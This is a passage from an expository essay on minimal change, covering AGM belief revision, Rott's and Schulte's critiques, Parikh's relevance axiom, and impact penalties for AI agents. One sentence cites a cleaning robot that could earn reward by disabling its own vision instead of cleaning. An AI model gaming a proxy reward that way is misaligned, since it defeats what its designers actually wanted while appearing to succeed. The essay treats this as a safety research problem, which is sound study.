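# Minimal change as a principle: from belief revision to model editing and low-impact agents

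## What a smallest change is and the choices it requires

The principle of minimal change is to make a required change to something while keeping the rest of it as close as possible to how it was. Philosophers and logicians apply the principle to beliefs that turn out to be false, statisticians to probabilities, and engineers to databases, language models and robots. It is easy to follow when the parts of a thing are independent, but they usually depend on one another.

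Which change is smallest depends on what is counted. Suppose a shared office calendar lists a design review on Tuesday 12 May, a room booking for the same day, and a reminder to the participants on Monday 11 May. The review is really on Thursday 14 May, and a colleague needs to correct the calendar. If she changes only the review's date, the calendar will show a room on Tuesday that nobody needs, no room on Thursday, and a reminder three days ahead instead of one. She could instead move all three entries. If she counts altered entries, correcting the date alone is the smaller change, because it alters one entry instead of three. If she counts broken relations (the room goes with the meeting, and the reminder falls the day before), moving everything is the smaller change, because it breaks none, while correcting the date alone breaks two. She probably won't notice this choice, because she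 knows what the calendar is for, but a program that does the same job needs someone to tell it which count to use.

Software engineers have met nearly the same case. A bidirectional transformation is a program that keeps two related documents or models consistent when people edit either of them. Cheney, Gibbons and colleagues (2016) observe in *On principles of Least Change and Least Surprise for bidirectional transformations* that users do not want the program to disrupt their deliberate decisions with changes "beyond the strictly necessary". They add that engineers had often alluded to a principle of least change but had seldom addressed it directly. They propose instead that the program should not gratuitously surprise its user. For the calendar, the least surprising repair is probably to move all three entries, which is also the largest change by count.

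### The common form

Most methods built on the principle share one form. Let x be the present state, S the set of all states that meet the success condition (whatever the new state must satisfy), and d a measure for comparing the sizes of changes. The method then chooses a state y in S for which d(x, y) is as small as possible. In the example, S contains every calendar with the review on 14 May, even those with all other entries deleted, which only d rules out.

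Without a success condition, the smallest change would be no change at all. Rott rejects this reading in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* because people who never change their minds, though very economical with their beliefs, could not interact successfully with the world. With the condition, the same form applies to quite different things. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) applies it to beliefs, so that someone who accepts new information keeps their belief state as close as possible to the initial one. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2025) applies it to probabilities and describes a decision maker who hears that 80% of similar patients improved under a treatment. S is then the set of all probability assignments that give improvement a chance of 0.8, and she adopts the one nearest to her earlier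 assignment.

Four choices have to be in place before anyone can minimise anything.

One choice is the success condition, which states what must change. Two possible conditions are "the review is on 14 May" and "the review is on 14 May and has a room that day". Moving the room booking is required under the second condition, but under the first it is an extra change that counts against the result. Many disagreements about whether a change was minimal are disagreements about the success condition.

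Another choice is how to describe the state. If the review moves, a calendar that stores the reminder as "Monday 11 May" needs a separate change to the reminder, while one that stores it as "one day before the review" does not, even though both calendars look the same on the screen. *Belief Revision and Relevance* makes the corresponding point that what counts as a minimal change in beliefs depends largely on the model of a belief state that one adopts.

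The size of a change also depends on the baseline, the state it is measured from. Suppose someone moved the room booking by mistake an hour ago. Putting it back changes the current calendar but restores yesterday's. The choice of baseline has larger consequences for machines that act over time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that loses reward in proportion to the distance between the present state of the world and the initial one. Such a robot would avoid changing things itself, but it would also resist changes made by people and by nature. The initial state is only one possible baseline.

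The last choice is the measure d itself, and two versions of it gave different answers in the calendar example. A measure is privileged if the problem alone determines it, regardless of the chooser's purposes or vocabulary. The main theoretical question about minimal change is whether any privileged measures exist, and the answer may differ for beliefs, probabilities, models and robots.

Even after all four choices are made, there may not be exactly one smallest change. Several changes may tie, so a method also needs a rule for choosing among them or combining their results. There may also be no smallest change. If a room is at 18 degrees and must be warmer than 20, raising it to 20.1 degrees is a smaller change than raising it to 20.2, raising it to 20.01 is smaller still, and so on without end. Logicians run into more serious cases of this kind. *Model Change for Description Logic Concepts*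 (2026) reports that in some logics it is impossible to define an operation that satisfies principles of minimal change.

One variant drops the strict demand for the smallest change. The designer of an agent subtracts a multiple of d from the agent's reward, rather than fixing S and minimising d within it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) set out this general scheme in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. The multiplier, λ, sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of change, so the agent will still make a large change if it gains enough reward by doing so.

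### Terms for beliefs, probabilities and trained systems

A belief set is a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, gives the example of a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. The belief set built on these also contains "the bird in the trap is white", whether or not anyone has drawn that conclusion. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of the four entries must be removed, but logic does not determine which.

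A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence of the language is either true or false. A language with two independent sentences, say "the review is on Thursday" and "the room is free", has four possible worlds. A belief set corresponds to the set of worlds in which everything believed is true. If someone believes only that the review is on Thursday, that set contains two of the four worlds.

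Measures of change vary in strength. A distance assigns each pair of states a number that is zero only if the states are identical and is the same in both directions. Going through a third state never makes the total distance shorter. A divergence also assigns a number that is zero only for identical states, but the number may depend on direction, and a detour may make the total smaller. An ordering only ranks states as closer or farther, without assigning numbers, like the concentric spheres around a belief set that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes. An ordering is enough to pick a nearest state, but a penalty has to be a number so that it can be subtracted from a reward.

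The measure that recurs most often for probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an old and a new probability distribution over the same outcomes ω it is

KL(new‖old) = Σ new(ω) · log( new(ω) / old(ω) )

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Each term compares the new probability of an outcome with its old one, and the new probabilities serve as weights. KL(old‖new) swaps the two distributions throughout. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) sets KL divergence, which is not a distance, beside one of the simplest measures that is: the sum of the absolute differences between old and new probabilities.

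An example with two outcomes shows how much can hang on the direction. A doctor puts a patient's risk of a disease at 20%. A report then says that the risk is either 5% or 40%, depending on a factor nobody has checked, and she has to adopt one of the two figures. Which is the smaller change? With natural logarithms, the results are these:

| Measure of change | From 20% to 5% | From 20% to 40% | Smaller change |
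|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.30 | 0.40 | to 5% |
| KL(new‖old) | 0.094 | 0.105 | to 5% |
| KL(old‖new) | 0.140 | 0.092 | to 40% |

Which figure is nearer depends on the direction in which the formula is applied. KL(old‖new) uses the old probabilities as weights, so it is high when the new distribution gives very little probability to something that had a substantial probability before, and the move to 5% cuts the probability of disease to a quarter of its old value. If the new distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that the old one gave a positive probability, KL(old‖new) is infinite, while KL(new‖old) can stay modest. The reverse holds when an outcome goes from zero to positive probability. Dominiak and colleagues use an either-or report like the doctor's, with risks of 9% or 17%, and conclude that people with the same prior and the same information may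 end up with different beliefs because they use different divergences, even if they all follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

Several later cases concern language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine those probabilities. Training adjusts the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised body of text. A change to a model can be measured in at least two ways, by how much its weights change or by how much its outputs change, and a tiny change in the weights can cause a large change in the outputs.

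A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or response in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trying actions and collecting reward, a numerical score. The reward used in training is a proxy reward if it stands in for what the designer wants. Amodei and colleagues show how the two can differ with the example of an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. The robot could earn that reward by cleaning the office or by disabling its own vision.

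### Where the idea comes from

Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, trace the idea of minimal change to the pragmatist philosophers Charles Peirce and William James, though they add that its systematic foundations are much younger. The best-known statement is in Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which compares human knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only along the edges. When an experience contradicts it, some statement has to be revised, but there is much latitude about which. Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street could in principle claim to have hallucinated or amend the laws of logic. In practice people give up the statement that there are brick houses there, because of what Quine called a natural tendency to "disturb the total system as little as possible". The passage is closer to an observation about what people do than to advice, though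 later writers have read it as advice. Quine also said that the quest for simplicity guides the choice, along with conservatism.

The logic of theory change grew out of this kind of question and the practical problem of updating a database without making it contradict itself. Programmers were building systems to do this in the 1970s. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the framework that has dominated the subject since, known by their initials as AGM, with a list of postulates for rational changes of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors on conditional sentences. Minimal change was the field's stated motive from the beginning. Rott, himself a contributor, later collected a page of such statements from his colleagues and argued that their theories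 did not really follow the maxim, and that even its meaning was hard to spell out.

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, raised what became known as the frame problem, the question of how to describe in logic what an action does without also listing everything it leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules, one for painting an object and one for moving it. A logical system with only these rules cannot conclude that a blue object is still blue after someone carries it into the garden. One can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its color, but M actions and N properties would require almost M × N such rules. The usual remedy is to assume by default that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does, which is called the common sense law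 of inertia. Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem, but the wider problem of how a reasoner could know that it has found everything its action changed has proved harder to solve.

The question came up again in 2016 as a safety problem, when Amodei and colleagues asked how to keep a robot from knocking over a vase that stands on its quickest route if its reward depends only on the box it has to carry. They noted in a footnote that this seemed related to the frame problem. It is related, but the robot's designer has to decide what should stay the same, while McCarthy and Hayes wanted to predict what will.

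### Why people want the smallest change

Gärdenfors favors minimal change because information is "in general not gratuitous", meaning that it does not come free. One should therefore not throw it away needlessly. Someone with this motive cares much more about what a change removes than about what it adds, and will want to weigh some losses more heavily than others. For instance, a law of nature explains more than a single observation does, so it is worth more effort to keep. Gärdenfors concedes that the amount of information lost is difficult to define precisely, so he falls back on entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how unwilling the believer is to give them up.

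A second motive for making small changes is that a new arrangement is untested, whereas one that people have lived with for years has presumably shed its worst faults. Amodei and colleagues apply this to a robot's surroundings, which are already fairly good by human standards, so "a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good". *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) goes further and treats the state of a room when a robot enters it as evidence of what people want, since people have already arranged it to suit themselves. The argument depends on the existing state being good, so it gives no reason to stay close to a belief that was wrong from the start. Baccini and colleagues also point out that minimal revision cannot learn everything that less conservative methods can.

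Designers of agents also favor small changes because they cannot write down everything they want. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives the example of a person who asks a robot to move a box and also wants it not to break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into people. Such a list could go on indefinitely, and "change as little as possible" is an easy substitute for the missing items. Lindner and colleagues call a penalty on large changes a coarse approximation of the designer's unstated wishes, which seems right. Such a penalty counts a change everybody would welcome as heavily as one everybody would hate, unless the measure of change reflects what people care about.

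These motives often lead to the same action, which may be why people seldom separate them, but they can conflict. Suppose the Thursday slot for the design review is already full. The colleague can delete the entry for a client call, which contains the only record of the client's contact details, or she can move three internal meetings by an hour each. Deleting the call alters one entry instead of three, but it destroys information. Moving the meetings loses no information, but it disrupts the plans of everyone who attends them. If she wants to protect the record, she should move the meetings. If she wants to protect other people's arrangements, she has to find out who would be affected by each option, and the calendar may not contain that information.

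## Revising a set of beliefs

A colleague believes that the design review is not on Thursday and that the client is coming to it. She then learns that she was wrong and the review had been scheduled for Thursday all along. Should she still expect the client? Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, in *On the logic of theory change*, set out the AGM method for answering such questions.

Here p stands for "the review is on Thursday" and q for "the client is coming". The colleague's belief set is K = Cn(¬p, q), the set of all logical consequences of ¬p ("not p") and q. Rott uses the same K, without the story, to test whether AGM revision makes the smallest change.

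### Contracting, then adding

AGM theory has three operations. Expansion, K+p, adds p to K along with everything that then follows, and removes nothing. Contraction, K÷p, removes p and as much else as necessary to stop p from following, and adds nothing. Revision, K*p, accepts p and keeps the beliefs consistent. The colleague cannot simply expand, because K already contains ¬p, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. She has to make room for p before she adds it:

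K*p = (K÷¬p) + p

This is called the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi. The colleague first stops believing that the review is not on Thursday, which leaves her with no opinion about the day, and then adds the belief that it is on Thursday.

Contraction is the difficult step. If equivalent sentences count as one, K contains eight beliefs, most of which people would not normally mention. One is q → ¬p, "if the client is coming, the review is not on Thursday", which she holds only because she believes ¬p. If she deleted only ¬p, q and q → ¬p would together imply it again.

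Alchourrón and colleagues start from the largest subsets of K that do not imply ¬p, which they call remainders. There are two here. One is Cn(q), which keeps the belief about the client. The other is Cn(p ↔ ¬q), which keeps the odd belief that exactly one of p and q is true. She cannot keep both, because together they imply ¬p. A selection function picks the best remainder or remainders, and the contracted set consists of whatever the selected ones have in common. Logicians call this partial meet contraction. The colleague has three options:

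| Remainders selected | Beliefs after contraction | Beliefs after adding p |
|---|---|---|
| Cn(q) | Cn(q) | Cn(p, q): Thursday, and the client is coming |
| Cn(p ↔ ¬q) | Cn(p ↔ ¬q) | Cn(p, ¬q): Thursday, and the client is not coming |
| Both | Cn(p ∨ q) | Cn(p): Thursday, and no opinion about the client |

Selecting a single remainder loses as little as possible, but it leaves the colleague with opinions she has no grounds for. Suppose she doesn't know whether the projector works. Because she believes ¬p, logic commits her both to "if the review is on Thursday, the projector works" and to "if the review is on Thursday, the projector does not work". Any single remainder keeps one of the two. Once she adds p, she therefore has an opinion about the projector, and about every other question her language can express, although she learned only the day of a meeting. Selecting all the remainders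 loses too much, because she then keeps only the consequences of p, a result that Rott calls amnesic.

### The postulates

The AGM framework sets six basic conditions and two supplementary ones (the last two in the table) that any reasonable revision should meet. It does not specify which remainders are best. The symbol ∈ means "is in", and ⊆ means "is included in".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
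|---|---|---|
| Closure | K*p = Cn(K*p) | The revised set contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K*p | The believer accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K*p ⊆ K+p | She believes nothing that does not follow from her old beliefs and p. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K*p = K+p | If p does not contradict her beliefs, she adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | K*p is consistent if p is | Only a contradictory input can make her beliefs contradictory. |
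| Extensionality | If p and r are equivalent, then K*p = K*r | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K*(p ∧ r) ⊆ (K*p)+r | Learning p and r together yields no more than revising by p and then adding r. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬r ∉ K*p, then (K*p)+r ⊆ K*(p ∧ r) | It also yields no less, if r is compatible with the beliefs revised by p. |

Rott found a form of the two supplementary postulates that is easier to understand. Given the six basic postulates, the two are equivalent to requiring that learning "p or r" give the same result as learning p, the same result as learning r, or the beliefs common to those two results.

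The field's central theorems show which constructions satisfy these conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a revision operation satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if it can be defined from partial meet contraction using the Levi identity. It satisfies all eight if and only if the selection function always picks the best remainders according to a single transitive ranking.

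Critics have objected most to Success, because some statements may be so implausible that nothing should make a person believe them. In semi-revision, one of several alternatives, the believer accepts an input only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. This alters Success but not the measure of change.

### Ranking beliefs and ranking worlds

There are two common ways to supply the ranking. One is entrenchment, which ranks sentences. The ranking has to respect logic, so if one sentence implies another, the implied sentence is at least as entrenched, because nobody can give up a consequence and keep what implies it. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as the weaker of its parts. Sentences the person does not believe are at the bottom, and only logical truths are at the top. Under the rule for revision, q belongs to K*p if p → q is more entrenched than ¬p. The colleague,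 for example, knows that she has to give up ¬p, and she asks whether "if the review is on Thursday, the client is coming" is entrenched enough to keep when she does.

The other way, which is easier to picture, comes from *Two modellings for theory change* (Grove, 1988). It ranks possible worlds by plausibility, and this ranking is called a plausibility ordering. The worlds where everything in K is true form the central sphere, and each larger sphere adds less plausible worlds. Revising by p selects all the worlds where p is true from the smallest sphere that contains any. The new beliefs are the sentences true in all of the selected worlds.

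Rott's version of the example uses the following ordering. It would suit a client who is nearly always free on Thursdays.

| Day of the review | Client | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Not Thursday | Coming | 0 (what she believes now) |
| Not Thursday | Not coming | 1 |
| Thursday | Coming | 2 |
| Thursday | Not coming | 3 |

The nearest world with a Thursday review is at distance 2, and in that world the client is coming. The revised set is therefore Cn(p, q), and the colleague still expects the client. Entrenchment gives the same answer. A belief's entrenchment is the distance to the nearest world in which it is false, so q has entrenchment 1, ¬p has 2 and p → q has 3. Since p → q is more entrenched than ¬p, q stays. Grove proved that the spheres and the transitive rankings of remainders produce exactly the same revisions, and entrenchment produces them too.

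Swapping the last two rows of the table leads the colleague to conclude that the client is not coming, and putting them at the same distance leaves her with no opinion. All three orderings satisfy all eight postulates, so the answer to her question comes entirely from the ordering. Almeida and Casals note that AGM theory offers little guidance on how to get an ordering from users, data or experts. They add that the computation is co-NP-complete, which means nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on every case as the belief set grows.

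In some logics other than ordinary propositional logic, some AGM revisions correspond to no transitive ranking of worlds. Horn logic, a restricted language of simple if-then rules, is one example. Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) discuss such logics in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* and prove that this cannot happen in any logic that can always join two sentences with "or".

### Is this the smallest change?

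Textbooks usually say that minimal change is a principle behind AGM. Falakh and colleagues list it as one of three, after success and consistency, and attribute it to the conditions that correspond to Inclusion, Vacuity and the two supplementary postulates, though they call it only "Minimal Change of some sort". Rott thinks that only Inclusion and Vacuity can be read this way, and that they place no constraint on the revision when the new information contradicts the old beliefs, which is the interesting case.

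One simple policy satisfies all eight AGM postulates. It adds the input to K if the two are compatible, and otherwise discards everything except the input's consequences. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, calls this the trivial update and complains that the AGM axioms do not exclude it. A person who followed it and learned that she had the wrong day for a meeting would lose unrelated beliefs too, such as what her own name is.

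Rott's Observation 1 rules out the most direct way of supplementing the postulates with a rule such as "among the permitted revisions, choose one that differs least from K". A candidate revision here is any consistent belief set that contains p, and it differs from K on every sentence that is in one of the two sets but not in the other. One candidate would clearly be a smaller change than another if the sentences on which it differed from K were a proper subset of those on which the other did. If K is consistent and contains ¬p, this is never true of any two candidates.

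The proof is short. Let K₁ and K₂ be distinct candidates. One of them, say K₂, contains a sentence r that the other lacks.

- The sentence p → r is in K, because ¬p is. It is in K₂, because r is. It is not in K₁, because K₁ contains p and would then contain r as well. So K₁ differs from K on p → r, and K₂ does not.
- The sentence p ∧ r is in K₂. It is not in K, which is consistent and contains ¬p, and it is not in K₁, which lacks r. So K₂ differs from K on p ∧ r, and K₁ does not.

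So each candidate differs from K on some sentence where the other agrees with K. In the colleague's case, let r be q. She loses "if the review is on Thursday, the client is coming" if she gives up her opinion about the client, and gains "the review is on Thursday and the client is coming" if she keeps it. Rott compares the result with David Miller's refutation of Popper's account of nearness to the truth.

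Counting the differences does not help. Two atoms generate sixteen non-equivalent sentences, and each of her three options differs from K on eight of them. Adding the projector as an open question raises the total to 256 sentences. The count is then lowest, at 72, if she forgets about the client, and it is 96 if she continues to expect the client but has no view about the projector.

If all candidates are equally minimal, there seem to be two options, both bad. The believer may adopt any candidate she likes, in which case the principle doesn't guide her choice. Or she may keep only what all the candidates have in common, which is the consequences of p, and so again lose all her other beliefs.

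Entrenchment lets some losses count for more than others, and the usual maxim is to give up the least entrenched beliefs first. Rott's Observation 2 shows that AGM revision can do the reverse, giving up a more entrenched belief and keeping a less entrenched one. This happens in the colleague's case. Her beliefs q and q → ¬p together imply ¬p, but neither does so alone, so she has to give up at least one of them. Since q has entrenchment 1 and q → ¬p has entrenchment 2, the maxim tells her to give up q, but under AGM revision she keeps q and gives up q → ¬p.

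The reason is that q also follows from p ∨ q and p → q, and the procedure removes neither. Rott proves that a conflicting pair of this kind always exists if the revision is not amnesic and ¬p is not among the least entrenched beliefs. He blames the maxim and not the procedure. That seems right, since it is sensible to keep expecting a client who is usually free on Thursdays. So "give up what is least entrenched" does not describe what AGM revision does, at least when one applies the maxim to two conflicting beliefs at a time.

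### Attempts to rescue the principle

Rott considers several defences. The most natural is that he has looked at the wrong operation, and that a revision should be measured by the contraction inside it. A contraction only removes beliefs, so contractions can be compared by inclusion, and a larger contracted set has lost less. But this comparison no longer settles which change is smaller once the new belief is added. Contracting to Cn(q) loses less than contracting to Cn(p ∨ q). After adding p, however, the colleague who contracted less has kept more of her old beliefs and also acquired more new ones, such as p ∧ q. Her revision counts as the smaller change only if losses matter more than gains.

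Contraction also has its own postulate, Recovery, which looks like a direct statement of minimal change. It requires that if someone gives up p and then takes it back, all her original beliefs return, or K ⊆ (K÷p)+p. This works for a person who loses and regains the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket, but it fails in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, finds out that the book is a novel, and gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. If she later learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child, Recovery requires her to believe in the son and the daughter again. In a stronger counterexample, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, gives up the belief that he is a criminal, and then hears that he is a shoplifter. A shoplifter is a criminal, so Recovery requires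 this person to believe again that George is a mass murderer.

Even where Recovery is harmless, it does not help with revision. It preserves each lost belief r only in the form "if ¬p, then r", which would restore r if ¬p were added back. The Levi identity adds p instead, so these conditionals do not restore the lost beliefs. Recovery also does not rule out amnesic changes.

According to the encyclopedia's 2026 revision, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction for belief sets that does without the Recovery postulate. The best-known contraction without it, severe withdrawal, implies that for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them requires giving up the other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then she cannot give up the first belief without losing the second, or the reverse, or both.

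Another defence cites the theorems showing that every revision satisfying the eight postulates is equivalent to choosing the nearest worlds in some ordering, and concludes that AGM revision must minimise something. Rott replies that the postulates do not protect old beliefs from new information that contradicts them, and a theorem about the postulates cannot add such protection. The ordering may also be only a technical device, since one could reverse it and speak of the farthest worlds without changing the mathematics. The strongest objection is that ties in the ordering allow amnesia. Even the trivial update counts as a minimal change if all the worlds outside the centre are placed at the same distance. Since one can always construct an ordering afterwards to fit the result, that ordering is not a privileged measure of change.

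One could instead treat the ordering as part of the belief state and change it as little as possible too. Rott objects that this approach handles recent information badly over successive revisions.

The remaining defence is that only true beliefs are worth keeping, so a believer should minimise the loss of truths. This brings back the problem with the projector. Rott proves that a revision that contradicts earlier beliefs loses as few truths as possible only if it leaves the believer with an opinion on every question. He also shows that such a revision always loses some truth unless the believer ends up knowing every truth, even if she started from an error and everything she now believes is true. Suppose the projector is broken and the colleague does not know it. While she wrongly believed ¬p, she was committed to the true claim "either the review is not on Thursday or the projector is broken".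 She loses that truth when she corrects her mistake.

Hardly anyone would regret losing this sentence, since the colleague had no reason to believe it apart from the false belief that produced it. The proof of Observation 1 also relies on sentences of this kind, such as p → r. It therefore shows that closed sets of sentences are too uniform to support a measure of change, but a measure may still be possible for beliefs with more structure.

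### Losses against gains

In *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, Schulte (2001) considers the sentences a revision retracts from K separately from those it adds. The Pareto principle of decision theory is that one should reject an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. So a revision is Pareto-minimal if no other revision that contains the input retracts less without adding more, or adds less without retracting more.

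Schulte illustrates the trade-off with a cognitive scientist who believes only that if SOAR, an AI system, is not intelligent, then no machine is. She then learns that SOAR is not intelligent. If she keeps her conditional, she retracts nothing but adds the belief that no machine is intelligent. If she drops the conditional, she avoids that conclusion but retracts a belief. Both changes are Pareto-minimal.

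Under AGM she has no choice. Her beliefs did not contradict the input, so Vacuity obliges her to add it and accept whatever follows. Yet a real scientist might well decide that she had been too confident about SOAR, and it would be strange to call that an excessive change of mind. Schulte proves that a revision by p is Pareto-minimal if and only if it meets these conditions:

- it contains p;
- everything in it follows from K and p together;
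- if K already contained p, nothing changes.

When K leaves p undecided, these conditions permit the AGM result K+p and any weaker belief set that still contains p. When K contains ¬p, the middle condition excludes nothing, because everything follows from a contradiction, so any belief set containing p qualifies. This agrees with Rott's Observation 1, since Schulte uses the same comparison by inclusion.

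The distinctive half of Vacuity forbids a believer to drop anything when the input is compatible with her beliefs. Schulte reports in *Minimal Belief Change and Pareto-Optimality* that she complies with it exactly if she gives absolute priority to avoiding retractions and considers additions only afterwards. This priority fits Gärdenfors's wish not to waste information, but if she also applied it to inputs that contradict her beliefs, she would end up with an opinion about every projector. AGM theorists follow the priority only where it is harmless, which is reasonable, but no single measure of change explains it.

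The conflict between losses and gains disappears when revision applies to a belief base, which is the set of beliefs a person holds in their own right and not merely because they follow from others. Schulte proves that the Pareto-minimal consistent revisions of a base are those that remove just enough basic beliefs to avoid contradicting the input and then add only the input. If someone's only basic belief is p and she learns ¬p, she ends up with ¬p and no opinion about anything else.

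The result now depends on which beliefs are basic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. These are Abe's basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are identical. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, each makes the smallest change to his own base, but Abe still expects Ms. Smith to vote for the subsidy while Bob now expects her not to.

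### Leaving unrelated beliefs alone

Parikh proposes a requirement that concerns the subject of the beliefs a revision touches and not their number. If he finds out that he was wrong about where his children are, he should not change his mind about the coming election in India. (People who edit facts in language models apply a similar test when they check that unrelated answers stay the same.)

To make this precise, Parikh defines when a belief set splits. A belief set K splits along a division of the language's atoms into non-overlapping groups if K can be generated from sentences that each use atoms from only one group. For example, in a language with atoms a, b, c and d, the belief set Cn(a ∧ (b ∨ c)) splits along {a}, {b, c} and {d}. The atoms b and c stay together because the person believes that at least one of them is true without knowing which. Parikh proves that every belief set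 in a finite language has a unique finest splitting, and Kourousias and Makinson extend this result to infinite languages in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*.

The relevance requirement, his axiom P, then reads as follows. Suppose K = Cn(A, B), where A and B belong to separate groups of atoms, and the input C uses only atoms from A's group. Then

K*C = (Cn(A) *′ C) + B

where *′ is a revision within A's group. The believer revises the part that the input is about and carries the rest over unchanged. What counts as separate depends on what she believes. If someone believes only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, then discovering that Susan is not beautiful should not affect the belief about Barbara. If he also believes that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a model, the two beliefs no longer split and the discovery may affect both.

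AGM does not imply this. *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) gives the counterexample of a person who believes two unrelated claims, a and b, learns ¬a, and comes to believe ¬a and ¬b. An AGM revision can produce this result. The trivial update is another counterexample.

In the colleague's case, the requirement determines the result without a supplied ordering. K = Cn(¬p, q) splits into a belief about the day and a belief about the client. The input concerns only the day, so q stays, and of the three options only Cn(p, q) remains. Aravanis and colleagues also show how relevance constrains entrenchment. If a belief set contains either each sentence of its language or that sentence's negation, as K does for p and q, a better supported belief must be more entrenched. The belief p → q follows from ¬p alone and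 also from q alone, so it has two independent supports, while ¬p has only itself. Hence p → q is more entrenched than ¬p. The same comparison decided the case earlier, but the ranking now comes from the structure of the beliefs rather than from the client's habits.

Relevance does not completely determine the ordering; for example, it leaves open whether "not Thursday, not coming" is more plausible than "Thursday, coming". It also only weakly constrains what should happen inside a group of connected beliefs. Parikh uses a crude procedure to prove that his axiom is compatible with the six basic postulates. When an input contradicts the existing beliefs, the procedure discards every group the input touches, replaces them with the input and keeps the other groups. If someone believes a, b ∨ c and d, and learns that a and b are both false, she keeps d but loses b ∨ c, although she could have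 kept b ∨ c by concluding that c is true.

Parikh does not accept the supplementary postulates, because he thinks that learning two things together may preserve more than learning them one after the other. Under his own procedure, suppose someone believes a and ¬b, and learns ¬a ∨ b. The input touches both groups, so she gives up both beliefs. If she then adds a ∨ b, she can conclude b, but she has lost a. Had she learned both sentences at once, the input would have been equivalent to b, and she would have kept a. The superexpansion postulate rules out this difference. Aravanis and colleagues report a later proof that other procedures satisfy Parikh's axiom and all eight postulates together. They also distinguish a weak reading of the axiom from a strong one. Unrelated beliefs stay the same under both, but only the weak reading lets them influence how the relevant part changes.

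If a large belief set splits into many small groups, revising it requires examining only the few that the input touches, which also avoids much of the computation that Almeida and Casals describe.

Splitting depends on which sentences count as atoms, a difficulty Parikh himself points out. Suppose his children Vikram and Uma have gone to a movie together, and he believes that neither is home. He then learns that Uma is home. If the atoms are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", the beliefs about the two children are separate, and he should go on believing that Vikram is out. If the atoms are "Uma is home" and "both are home or neither is", he should keep the belief that they are together and conclude that Vikram is home too. Parikh finds the second vocabulary natural here and notes that his theorems hold for either. With his original axiom, someone has to decide which facts are separate before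 relevance can protect any of them. *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (2022) defines language independence as a property of methods of belief change and offers a generalised version of the axiom.

The requirement also causes a problem when new information keeps arriving. Williams and her co-authors prove that Parikh's axiom is inconsistent, in a strong sense, with the dominant postulates for repeated revision, which Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed.

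## Revising beliefs repeatedly and tracking a changing world

AGM revision uses a plausibility ordering to turn one belief set into another, but it does not produce a new ordering. Someone who then learns a second thing has no rule for revising again. She cannot reuse the old ordering, because its most plausible worlds are still the ones that fit her beliefs before the first revision. The ordering has to change too, and the obvious proposal is to change it as little as possible.

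### Natural revision

Craig Boutilier developed this proposal in 1993 under the name natural revision. It moves the most plausible worlds in which the input is true to the centre and leaves all the others in their old order. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, call it the most conservative method of its kind, and they discuss an example by Darwiche and Pearl that makes trouble for it. A birdwatcher knows nothing about an animal, which Rott calls Fred. She is told that Fred is a bird, then sees that he is red, and finally hears from an expert that he is not a bird after all. Presumably she should go on believing that he is red, since the expert's finding had nothing to do with his color. Natural revision proceeds as follows:

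1. At the start all four worlds (red or not, bird or not) are at distance 0.
2. After "Fred is a bird", the two bird worlds are at 0 and the two others at 1.
3. After "Fred is red", the red bird is alone at 0. The bird of another color is at 1. The two non-bird worlds are at 2, still level with each other.
4. After "Fred is not a bird", both non-bird worlds move to the centre. Fred is red in one and not in the other, so the birdwatcher no longer has an opinion about his color.

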